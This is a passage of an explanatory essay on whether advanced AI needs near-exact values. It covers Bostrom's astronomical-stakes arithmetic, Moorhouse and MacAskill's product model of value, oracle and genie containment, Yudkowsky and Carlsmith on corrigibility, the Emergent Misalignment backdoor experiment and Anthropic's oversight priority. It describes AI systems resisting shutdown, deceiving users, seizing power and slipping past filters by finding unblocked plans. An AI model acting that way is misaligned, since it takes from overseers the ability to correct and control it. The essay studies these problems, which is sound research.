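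Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology, though a utilitarian might conclude that we should develop it as fast as we can. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay we could realistically cause would use up very little of that time, whereas an existential catastrophe could lose all of it. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, since 1% of a billion-year future is ten million years.

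*Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the value lost through delayed expansion from the value lost through failed or flawed expansion, and suggests the term "astronomical stakes" for the latter. An AI with slightly wrong values would cause a flawed expansion. If that expansion permanently wasted 1% of a billion-year future, it would do as much harm by the cosmic standard as ten million years of delay. A century of extra work on the AI's values would use up one ten-millionth of that future. The work would be worthwhile if it raised the expected share of the future's value by more than 0.00001 percentage points.

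If the stakes are astronomical, delay itself matters very little, but the risk of catastrophe during the delay still matters. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of some unrelated existential catastrophe, such as an engineered plague or a careless rival finishing first. Ten years of waiting would then cancel out a gain of one percentage point, so even someone who cares only about the astronomical stakes should wait at most about ten years for that gain, rather than ten million.

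The present-lives standard justifies less delay. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end death from disease and old age. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would lose about 60 million lives. A one-percentage-point reduction in the risk that the AI kills everyone would save about 80 million lives in expectation, which justifies a delay of up to about 16 months.

| Outlook | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point |
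|---|---|
| Cosmic standard, billion-year future, no other dangers | 10 million years |
| Cosmic standard, 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | about 10 years |
| Long-run human standard, a million years on Earth, no other dangers | 10,000 years |
| Present-lives standard, if a safe AI would end disease and ageing | about 16 months |

If nobody now alive will benefit from such medicine, the cases for speed and for safety are both weaker. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each living person, a huge disaster but one similar in scale to world poverty and disease.

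Bostrom also considered that living people might themselves survive long enough to use the stars' resources, which would make the difference between the standards less clear. More money does little for someone who is already rich, and he doubted that Bill Gates was dramatically happier than people with far less. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he saw no clear reason why the benefits of those should diminish. If they don't, a person who cares only about people alive now could have an astronomical stake in the future. That person would still need to be alive to benefit, so they couldn't wait ten million years.

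### Why the best futures might be a narrow target

So far, a small loss of value has been enough for the cosmic argument. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that the loss could easily be most of the value humanity might have achieved, even if nobody dies and everyone is delighted with the result.

They use gambles to measure the value of a future. Extinction is worth 0, and the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth 1. A future is worth 0.3 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is worth more than 0.9.

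Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and great happiness. War has ended, science is flourishing and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Most of us would be thrilled with this future, but they think it might still lose most of the achievable value, for reasons its inhabitants might never notice.

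One reason is that we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Another reason is how society treats digital minds, which might vastly outnumber people. Their lives could be much worse than necessary if people own them as they now own software. But if they get the vote, they could soon outvote humanity, and anyone who thinks human values have special importance might regard that as the real catastrophe.

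The right way to help people also becomes less obvious as technology improves. Today, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who also values knowledge and friendship will both usually recommend better health and less poverty. A civilisation that could design new kinds of mind would have to choose between these two views. It could build machines that feel continuous bliss and do nothing else, or fill the same space with minds that learn and form friendships. Each side might consider the other's choice an almost total waste.

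Mistakes like these have precedents. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several groups who regard the present world as a moral catastrophe, including opponents of abortion, many religious believers, and cosmopolitans who point to the millions of children dying of preventable diseases. These groups can't all be right, but it is quite possible for a rich society to have a terrible flaw that most of its members don't recognise.

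Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if very few likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and "easygoing" if many are. They think linear views, on which value is proportional to resources, are fussy in two ways. A mostly great future must use most of the resources within reach, and it must use them for almost exactly the right thing, because the best use is probably far better than nearly all the others. Their evidence that the best use is so much better includes a preliminary survey in which more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is fairly thin support for a claim about all possible uses of resources. But if the claim is true, an AI that filled the universe with slightly the wrong kind of happy mind might lose most of the achievable value.

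### Multiplying ten factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. One flaw could then spoil an otherwise excellent future. In their example, five of six factors score at least 0.87 and the sixth scores 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

In this model, a future can do badly without any conspicuous failure. If there are ten factors and each scores 0.8, the future's value is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. If each scores 0.5, the value is about 0.001. To reach 0.9, all ten factors would have to score about 0.99. This requirement is the closest anyone has come to an argument for near-perfect values.

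These figures compare each future with a perfect one, where every factor scores 1, but the essay defines value relative to the best *feasible* future. Suppose, as in the essay's version of the model, that the ten factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only about one future in 10,000 would then score above 0.11. A world with 0.8 on everything, which seemed to lose nearly nine-tenths of its potential value, is therefore about as good as the best feasible future. A world with 0.5 on everything still achieves less than 1% of the best feasible value. But if a well-designed superintelligence could bring every factor close to 1, near-perfection would be feasible, and the world of 0.8s would fall far short of it.

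The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. With ten independent factors, about one future in 1,200 would be mostly great. If all ten had the same score in any given future, it would be about one in 15. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since a society that thinks carefully about freedom is more likely to think carefully about digital minds. Nobody knows how many factors there are, and we can make the future look worse just by splitting one factor into two.

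The value of a single life can also depend on factors that multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone with good friends and plenty of money may be much worse off than those advantages suggest if they also have severe chronic pain. An AI that looked after living people but got one such factor badly wrong could spoil their lives in the same way. This is the earlier problem of goods that can't replace one another, and it is a reason for precision under the present-lives standard. But factors such as the number of galaxies settled matter only to people who care about the distant future.

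A narrow target doesn't necessarily mean we should specify the right values in advance. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) says we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He wants society to reach "viatopia", a state from which it can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He also wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values rather than just accept correction. His approach is closer to Bostrom's indirect normativity than to an exact list of human values.

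### A tiny share of the best can be wonderful

Moorhouse has since warned against picturing a future worth 0.001 as barren. The joy and freedom in it would be real, and there could be far more of both than humanity has ever enjoyed. Our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best possible value even if we removed all its suffering.

The product model can illustrate his point. Suppose the present world scores 0.3 on each of the ten factors. A future that scores 0.5 on each is worth only about 0.001, but it is 165 times as good as the present. People who lived through the change would have little reason to care that a perfect future would be a thousand times better.

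The distinction matters most when we have to choose between making survival more likely and making the future better. MacAskill illustrates the reasoning from astronomical stakes with an 80% chance that humanity survives this century and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if it does. Eliminating the risk would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future ideal without reducing the risk would add 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from just 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

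This exchange is terrible by the present-lives standard. A 20% chance of killing eight billion people means 1.6 billion expected deaths, and those eight billion would get nothing in return if the improvement came from better use of distant galaxies. MacAskill doesn't claim that only consequences matter, and he accepts that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival.

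An even starker choice is between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. If value is proportional to resources, and the utopia occupies one star system out of 10^22, the gamble is about 10^17 times as valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that someone could accept this valuation and still think it wrong to take the gamble. But they also find something intuitively wrong with valuing tiny chances of grand futures so highly.

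### If more stars add less value

We can avoid this result if value has diminishing returns and an upper bound. For example, suppose a future that makes good use of n star systems is worth n/(n + 1). One star system then gives 0.5, 99 give 0.99, and 10^22 give almost exactly 1. An AI that wasted 1% of the 10^22 would reduce the value by only about 10^-24, and one that wasted 99.99% would reduce it by only about 10^-18. Someone who values the future this way can accept every figure in Bostrom's calculation and still not mind a sloppy AI, provided it does no harm.

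Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most bounded views are fussier than they look. If the bound applies to the universe as a whole, the total must include everything of value elsewhere. The universe may be infinite and may contain a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity's contribution would then be a tiny addition to an enormous total, and over such a small range even a bounded value function is almost linear. Our second galaxy would add about as much value as our first, so wasting half of what we could reach would lose about half of the value we could add. The mathematics is valid, but the argument makes the importance of our own waste depend on aliens we may never meet, which many people with bounded views will find hard to believe.

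One could apply the bound only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can prefer one option to another even when the second gives the universe a better chance of reaching any given level of value. They also ask how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose a civilisation uses 10^22 star systems, and one of them is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. If we apply the formula to goods and bads separately, we get almost 1 for the goods and 0.5 for the bads. Subtracting leaves just under 0.5, so one bad system is enough to stop the future from being mostly great.

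If we subtract the bads before applying the formula, the future is still worth almost 1. This view is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it implausible because of what they call scale tipping. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would be no better than extinction, yet adding one small utopia would make it mostly great.

Both results are strange. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate totals the more natural approach, but someone who can't believe that one bad star system outweighs half the value of 10^22 good ones may reasonably disagree. With separate totals, the AI would also need extreme precision in preventing suffering, but it could waste most of the stars and have rather crude ideas about what to do with the rest.

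Many people will be unsure which view is right, and one response is to average the scores that a future gets on each view. In one of the essay's examples, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. With equal weights the average is about 0.53, so a utopia on that scale would be mostly great. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to it with a historical example. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. In choices between outcomes of a fixed size, anyone using this method would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively favour methods that give the unbounded view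 more influence, at least when every option is better than extinction. If they are right, moral uncertainty is not a good reason to accept the easygoing view, though they don't claim to have settled the matter.

### Futures worse than extinction

A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. For example, an AI might spread wild animals that suffer across thousands of planets, or create digital minds and mistreat them. We can't fix this just by allowing negative scores, because the product of two negatives is positive. A future with −0.5 for happiness and −0.5 for justice would score 0.25, the same as a future with 0.5 for each.

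Moorhouse and MacAskill recognize that the future could be worse than extinction. Their example of moral uncertainty includes a view on which the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000. MacAskill says the series focuses on making good futures better, though he thinks we should take risks of astronomical suffering seriously.

Including futures with negative value changes which errors deserve the most attention. Suppose one AI is certain to produce a future worth 0.5. Another has a 95% chance of producing a perfect future, worth 1, and a 5% chance of producing one worth −10. The second has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45, so the mediocre AI is the better choice. A larger cosmos would scale up both values without changing which is higher. Under the cosmic standard, then, ruling out a few appalling mistakes may be a higher priority than improving an already good future.

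### The charge of a shared utopian ideology

Some critics would reject this whole way of thinking about the future. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, they argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from values rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

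According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), Gebru and Torres also argue that the bundle, like Christianity and other religions, relies on a contrast between utopia and apocalypse. The prospect of apocalypse has even spurred people in these movements to build AGI first, rather than stopping them from building it. So those who promise a glorious future and those who fear extinction may both believe that everything depends on AGI.

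According to the paper's abstract, the movement uses "the language of 'safety' and 'benefiting humanity' to evade accountability". This accusation is about how people use the word "safety" and does not claim that a powerful AI with bad goals would be harmless. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers go further and think the influence of these ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research.

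The charge is strongest against the cosmic standard. Calling a future without space settlement a catastrophe, or counting each second of delay as 10^29 lost lives, depends on a particular idea of what humanity is for. People who don't share that idea may reasonably ask who chose it. If it came from a small group with a shared ideology, the group's confidence is weak evidence that the idea is true. Outsiders might also want to discount the group's estimates of how soon superintelligence will arrive or how powerful it will be.

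This objection has much less force against the argument that a machine with an unlimited goal could kill people for their land and energy. That argument is about what such a machine would do, and whether its premises are true doesn't depend on who first thought of them. The same is true of the theorem about incomplete goals. Someone who finds every ideology in the bundle repellent could still worry about being killed by such a machine.

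The seven ideologies also don't all support the same standard. A transhumanist who wants to live for a thousand years may care only about people alive today, whereas a longtermist gives great weight to people who don't yet exist. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It can help describe who knows whom and which ideas are often held together, but it is too broad to show which standard a particular argument for precision depends on.

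In one respect, the criticism strengthens the demand for careful value loading. *Whose Safety?* argues that the proposed utopias claim to liberate all of humanity while leaving out Black and marginalised people. An AI that adopted such a narrow idea of humanity could do great harm to people alive now. Its designers might consider its values almost perfect, but the people it left out would disagree.

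Gebru and Torres would rather researchers worked on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols than tried to build AGI. If everyone did this, nobody would have to load values into a machine powerful enough to rule the world. People who accept the cosmic standard have less reason to object than one might expect, since on Bostrom's figures they could wait a very long time before building one. The strongest objection to waiting would come from people alive now who hope a superintelligence will keep them from dying.

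## AI systems that could be safe without exactly right values

People who hope a superintelligence will keep them from dying could make do with a machine that has no plans of its own for the world, but designs a cure for ageing when asked and then stops. Such a machine might need to understand much less about what people value than one that governed on their behalf.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

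In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorts possible machines by the job they do. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-range goals, so a machine that followed CEV would be a sovereign. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group post on the chapter, even an AI that worked in an office and never took over anything would count as a sovereign, and so would a person if people were artificial.

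The oracle looks easiest to make safe, because its final goal can be fairly simple. It should give truthful answers that don't manipulate anyone, and otherwise leave the world alone. Its designers don't have to specify how to weigh freedom against happiness. But an oracle whose only goal was accurate answers would have the same reason as the Riemann machine to turn the Solar System into computers. It would also have a reason to steer its users towards easy questions.

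Bostrom's remedy is to restrict the oracle's resources. It works from a stored body of information, such as a snapshot of the internet, and has a fixed maximum number of computational steps. It answers one question, which the programmers load in advance, and then shuts down. For the next question, they reset the machine and rerun the same program, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing what they ask later.

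Even an oracle that nobody trusts could be useful when an answer is easier to check than to find. Mathematicians could ask it for a proof and verify each step mechanically. For other questions, engineers could build several oracles with slightly different code, prevent them from communicating, and look only at answers they all agree on. Agreement would be some evidence of honesty, because a question has many possible misleading answers but only one true one.

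An oracle that only answers questions could still cause harm. If someone asks it for a plan and follows that plan, the result can be a perverse instantiation, just as if the AI had carried out the plan itself. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, also argues that an oracle would need goals. It has to decide what to investigate, how to interpret the evidence and how to improve its own code, and he thinks it can't do any of this well without them.

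A genie has to obey the intention behind a command, since one that took commands literally might kill everybody the first time we used it. But a genie that was very good at guessing our intentions would be hard to distinguish from a sovereign whose goal was to do whatever we would have commanded. Bostrom thinks the apparent safety advantage of a genie, that we can tell it to stop, is largely illusory, because a genie whose final goal is to carry out its present command will ignore the next one.

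It might help if the genie described the likely results of a command and asked for confirmation. But *Superintelligence 15* argues that the future is so complicated that any preview would leave out nearly everything, and the AI would mention an objectionable detail only if it suspected we would object. A preview is therefore useful when the AI knows it is unsure about our values, but not when it is wrong about them without realising it.

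Obedience also shifts some of the need for good values from the machine to its owner, because it gives enormous power to whoever issues the orders. An obedient superintelligence that belonged to a dictator could be dreadful for eight billion people while doing exactly what its designers intended. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accepts that even an oracle's owners could use it selfishly or destructively. A sovereign could in principle favour nobody and resist anyone who tried to change that, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for not simply ranking oracles above genies and genies above sovereigns.

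### Machines with modest ambitions

Bostrom uses "domesticity" to mean giving an AI final goals that limit its ambitions and activities. We would have to settle every trade-off that could arise to say how a superintelligence should behave in the world at large, but it might be feasible to say how it should behave in one narrow situation. For example, its goal could be to answer a question correctly while having as little other effect on the world as possible.

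Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), objects that the AI's idea of a small impact has to match ours, which is a significant engineering challenge. An AI that measured impact by the number of atoms it moved would rate flattening an empty sand dune as a huge impact and whispering the sentence that starts a war as a tiny one. Bostrom adds that the AI might discover that some concepts in its goal rest on a mistake, as chemists did with phlogiston, and would then have to decide what the goal meant. Still, these are difficulties with one or two concepts, and an AI could have the right idea of impact while knowing nothing about friendship or art.

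One commenter on *Superintelligence 14*, another post from the reading group, was surprised that Bostrom considers domesticity easier than specifying human values. Bostrom had argued that an AI with a modest goal, such as making a few paperclips, might fill the universe with computers. The best reply is probably that the paperclip goal limits what the AI produces but not the resources it uses. A domestic goal has to limit both without rewarding the AI for endlessly checking that it has complied.

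In chapter 9, Bostrom describes a machine that would cooperate without caring about people. Its final goal is to receive secret code numbers, or tokens, which its owners keep locked away and will destroy if it tries to seize them. The first token gives it 99% of the utility it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of the remainder, and so on. It would cooperate if, for example, cooperating carried less than a 1% risk of losing the next token and rebelling carried at least a 2% risk.

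Cooperating gives the AI an expected utility of more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, from the next token alone. If a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, rebelling gives it at most 0.98, even if success would bring it every token there is. The AI therefore cooperates, even though its values have nothing in common with ours.

The calculation depends on those two probabilities, and they could easily change. A superintelligence might be able to steal the tokens with very little risk. It might also doubt that its owners would keep paying, since people change their minds, raise their demands or fall ill. The owners can also reward good work only if they can recognise it, which becomes difficult when the AI is much cleverer than they are.

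All these machines rank some outcomes differently than their owners do. Bostrom thinks this needn't cause problems if designers are careful enough, because the two rankings can still match for outcomes that have a reasonable chance of happening. That is a much easier standard to meet than a match for every physically possible outcome. But he also says one could argue against introducing even limited disharmony between an AI's goals and ours.

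### Yudkowsky's two courses and his minimum bar

By 2022, Yudkowsky had largely given up on building a CEV machine first. In *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he lists reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He distinguishes two approaches. Developers could build a sovereign, which wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection and could safely be left to optimise every galaxy without accepting human correction. Or they could build a corrigible AI, which doesn't want exactly what we want "and yet somehow fails to kill us".

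He thinks both would fail. He considers human values too complicated to teach an AI on the first try. Corrigibility looks less hopeless to him, but he still calls it lethally unworkable, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to prevent people from switching it off. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off. MIRI's researchers looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown, but they didn't find one.

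Yudkowsky denies that he is asking for exact human values, proof of safety or certainty that nobody will die. He would accept an AI that performed some vital superhuman task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and adds that anybody who thinks he is asking for more has failed at reading comprehension.

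This is a very low bar. An AI could meet the billion-person version even if it had almost a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise killed nearly a billion people. With a population of eight billion, that comes to about 4.5 billion expected deaths. Someone who cares only about people now alive would accept this only if the alternative were worse, as Yudkowsky believes it is.

The bar defines failure by how many people die, not by how much of the cosmic endowment the AI might waste. So the demand that he says developers cannot meet does not rest on astronomical stakes. He does care about the wider loss, and elsewhere in the piece he predicts that on our present course machines will convert every galaxy within reach into something of insignificant value. But without that prediction, the argument would still be about whether anybody lives.

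If only a thousand people survived, the present-lives standard would count the result as almost as bad as extinction. Either of the other standards could count it as far better, because a thousand people might rebuild. Yudkowsky gives a more practical reason for setting the bar for survivors so low. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from certain death to anything less, and that anyone who managed this could cut the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. So the bar mainly reflects where he thinks the engineering is hard, and we can't infer from it which losses he would consider morally acceptable.

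The AI also has to be useful. A sponge is safe, he says, but building one doesn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He wants an AI that can do something drastic enough to prevent other people from building a dangerous one. His example, which he says he wouldn't actually recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. This requirement rules out many easy ways to make an AI safe, since a machine capable of such a task could also kill us.

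### Motives that reject actions

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith is more hopeful about corrigibility. He says that people discussing alignment have worried almost from the beginning that AI motives must be "exactly right." They argue that current techniques will produce AIs whose motives aren't exactly right, that the world such AIs most want would have almost no value for us, and that a superintelligent AI will be able to bring that world about.

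Carlsmith accepts value fragility for the sake of argument, but only for AIs that judge their actions by their long-term results and optimise for those results extremely hard. A sovereign would be such an AI, so he concludes that current techniques aren't good enough to build one. He doesn't think we should be trying to, and would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely.

The motives that matter most here are reasons to reject an action regardless of its results. An AI that wants there to be as few lies as possible will tell one lie today to avoid telling five next week, while an AI that refuses to lie will tell the truth today even though it foresees the five lies. Carlsmith wants an AI to treat instructions the way the second AI treats lying. It would check whether an action follows its instructions now, rather than try to maximise how often it obeys over its lifetime. So it would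 obey an order to shut down, even though it couldn't obey any orders afterwards.

Such an AI can still pursue ambitious projects. If you tell it to make you money over the next ten years, it will plan ten years ahead because following the instruction requires it, much as a kind person might work hard to save children because kindness requires it. If you cancel the instruction, the AI no longer has a reason to carry out the plan.

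Carlsmith thinks motives like these tolerate more error, and he illustrates this with pictures of cats. A program can very reliably sort photographs of cats from other photographs even if its concept of a cat differs slightly from ours. If we asked it for the most catlike image possible, the same small difference might produce something bizarre, because the program would search for the image that best fits its own concept. Refusing to do forbidden things is more like sorting photographs, because the AI only has to recognise a dangerous action when it considers one.

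He also compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produces the same behaviour in training. The two concepts must differ in some cases. But two honest people can also disagree about a strange hypothetical case, and we don't conclude that one of them will betray us as soon as something unusual happens. We would need a reason to think that the concepts differ in situations the AI will actually face, and that the difference leads it to seize power, before expecting a disaster.

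Even an AI that tried to be as schmonest as possible might behave oddly without being dangerous. Wanting a particular long-term result gives an AI a reason to acquire power, because power helps with almost any project, but choosing the most schmonest thing to say right now usually doesn't give it that reason.

This seems right, and it weakens the demand for exact values under all three standards, but it doesn't show how much error is safe. The opposing claim, which Carlsmith calls "the fragility of corrigibility", is that if one set of motives makes an AI safe, a slightly different set that leads to identical behaviour in training will probably make it seize power. He hasn't seen a good argument for this claim, though he says he is open to one.

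### Ways around a prohibition

People will want AIs that pursue long-term results, such as making money, while respecting limits, but those limits may not cover every route to power. An AI that hates lying, for example, could take over without telling a lie. This is called the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If we forbid one dangerous plan, the AI chooses the most similar plan that we forgot to forbid.

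This problem gets worse as an AI gains options, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the AI has a filter that catches 99% of dangerous plans, and that the filter's mistakes are independent. Suppose also that dangerous plans always make more money than safe ones, so the AI will choose a dangerous plan if any gets past the filter.

| Dangerous plans the AI can think of and carry out | Chance that at least one gets past the filter |
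|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | about 5% |
| 100 | about 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

The filter is equally good in every row, but it protects people only when there are few dangerous plans. So an AI that isn't trying to maximise honesty can still find the cases where its idea of honesty is wrong as it looks for ways to make money. Carlsmith concedes that such errors are bad when a rule has to restrain another powerful aim. He thinks they may matter less if that aim comes from the wish to follow instructions. If that wish fails in some strange situation, the AI may also lose its reason to make money, and so become useless rather than dangerous.

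The table also suggests that developers can reduce the number of dangerous plans available to an AI by restricting what it can access, watching what it does and making rebellion likely to fail. Carlsmith counts these measures as part of making an AI corrigible, because the AI only has to behave well in its actual circumstances and at its actual level of ability.

It is also unclear how strongly an AI should feel about its prohibitions. If it dislikes lying only a little, it may lie when that would let it rule the world. If it would do anything to avoid the slightest chance of lying, it may be too timid to be useful. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea, so developers will have to find a weight somewhere in between, which requires some precision, but only about a few motives.

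### From safe tests to dangerous situations

Developers can't test whether an AI would take over the world by giving it the chance. They have to train it in situations where it can't do much damage and hope it still behaves well in situations where it could. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith argues that getting good behaviour to carry over is much easier if the AI follows instructions in the safe situations and isn't faking, though he thinks attempts to prevent faking could easily fail.

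Yudkowsky and Soares expect the good behaviour not to last. They say today's AIs only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, whereas a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would have so many more options. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, and for most of history the desire for sex was enough to produce them. The invention of contraceptives made it clear that many people had never wanted as many children as possible.

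Carlsmith replies that the change doesn't have to be so abrupt. Developers could try to make an AI more intelligent only while it has no opportunity to rebel, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. He also points out that machine-learning systems often do reasonably well on inputs unlike those in their training. His example is again image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to use.

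He acknowledges an obvious limit to the comparison with images. If a program mistakes a cat for a dog, someone can correct it and try again. We may not get a second try with a superintelligence, so it would have to be far more reliable than an image classifier. But developers could conceivably make it that reliable without motivating it by exactly the right values.

More fundamentally, Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI's general ability to achieve goals will keep pushing it towards protecting itself and gaining power, even if it is trained to be corrigible. In *AGI Ruin*, he compares making such an AI corrigible to taking a system that has learned arithmetic and teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system might repeat this in training, but the rest of what it has learned will keep pushing it towards 444.

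Part of this view rests on coherence arguments. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a penny for each exchange and repeat the same three trades until all their money is gone. Yudkowsky has argued that a powerful AI won't waste resources this way, and so will behave as if it were maximising one consistent set of preferences. An AI that refuses to lie today, even when refusing leads to five lies next week, doesn't fit that description very well.

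Carlsmith answers that an AI that cares about not lying can be perfectly consistent at any given moment, even if what it cares about each time is not lying at that moment. The theorems behind the coherence arguments don't refer to time, so they don't rule this out. If such an AI does lose a little because of its scruples, the size of the loss matters, since people who want to succeed in the world usually gain more from charm and energy than from making themselves immune to clever sequences of bets.

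This is a good reply to the theorems, but it doesn't refute the comparison with arithmetic. An AI working on a ten-year project will keep finding that obedience sometimes gets in its way, and Carlsmith accepts that this tension is real. He also takes seriously the possibility that advanced minds strongly tend to act independently. Nobody has built such a mind yet, so the evidence on either side is indirect.

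By 2025, Yudkowsky was putting less weight on value fragility. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't emphasize it much because present technology is too crude to produce an AI with almost the right values, such as one that values love, happiness and novelty but not music. He expects an AI whose goals look roughly right in training, but which pursues something very different when it has more options. If that is his view, his case for alarm doesn't depend on tiny errors being fatal, because he expects the errors to be large.

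### The evidence from language models

Language models learn what people mean by happiness, honesty and harm from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas the old thought experiments imagined programmers struggling to explain happiness to a computer. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an October 2023 LessWrong post, Matthew Barnett argued that the models' ability to learn these concepts should change some minds. On his reading, Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI had treated it as a major difficulty to write down a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, could already do much of this when asked.

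Yudkowsky and other critics replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the difficulty was in making it care. Barnett had anticipated this reply. He claimed that developers now had a description of human values they could consult, and that this had once seemed very hard to get, but not that GPT-4 cared about anything.

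Barnett was right that one part of the problem had become easier. That isn't enough to make a sovereign safe, because a model that judges familiar situations well can still give a high score to some terrible outcome it has never been asked about, and a powerful optimiser would look for exactly that outcome. But it helps a good deal with a genie, which mostly needs to understand what people ordinarily mean by a command in order to carry it out sensibly.

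Carlsmith also takes comfort in how easily developers have got language models to behave well, including in situations somewhat unlike their training. He complains that people who treat each case of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard often learn nothing from the much more numerous cases of good behaviour. In November 2025, he wrote that AIs caught deceiving people or resisting shutdown had mostly been pursuing goals that humans could recognise, such as finishing a task. He hadn't seen a worrying case of an AI rebelling to pursue an alien long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

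A well-known 2025 experiment is less comforting. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave people malicious advice. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

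The effect seems to have depended on the assistant deceiving somebody. When the users in the training examples said they needed flawed code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same insecure code, but its other answers stayed normal. In another version, the flawed code appeared only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and hardly ever without it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

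The experiment shows that a narrow change in training can cause a broad change in how a model behaves. It doesn't show that value is fragile, which depends on what happens after training, when a powerful AI with slightly wrong values reshapes the world. If one bad example in a thousand could turn a kind AI into a cruel one, training would be extremely sensitive, but we still wouldn't know whether an almost perfectly kind AI would create a good world.

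If training is sensitive, developers need to check their data and test the finished model thoroughly, whatever job they intend to give it. But even a model that passes every reasonable test might be unfit to be a sovereign if value is fragile. A corrigible AI would avoid the problem of fragile value but not that of sensitive training, because careless training could also damage its willingness to accept correction.

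The experiment also doesn't establish that corrigibility is fragile. That claim concerns two AIs that behave identically in training, whereas the model in the main experiment had visibly learned to deceive its users. The version with the trigger phrase comes closer, since ordinary tests would have missed the problem, but the researchers planted the trigger deliberately. It shows that a model can have a large flaw that its good behaviour conceals, but not how often this happens by accident.

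### What Anthropic asks of its models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. In it, the company asks Claude to have good values, but during the present period of AI development it gives even higher priority to Claude not undermining legitimate human oversight. Its reason is that training is imperfect, so a model might have mistaken values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct the mistake.

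Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, and say so, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to get its way. Anthropic hopes that Claude's good values and its commitment to oversight will each protect people if the other fails. Each can therefore be somewhat wrong, provided they don't both fail badly at the same time. Carlsmith had proposed something similar in his essay, which he published when he was about to join Anthropic, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

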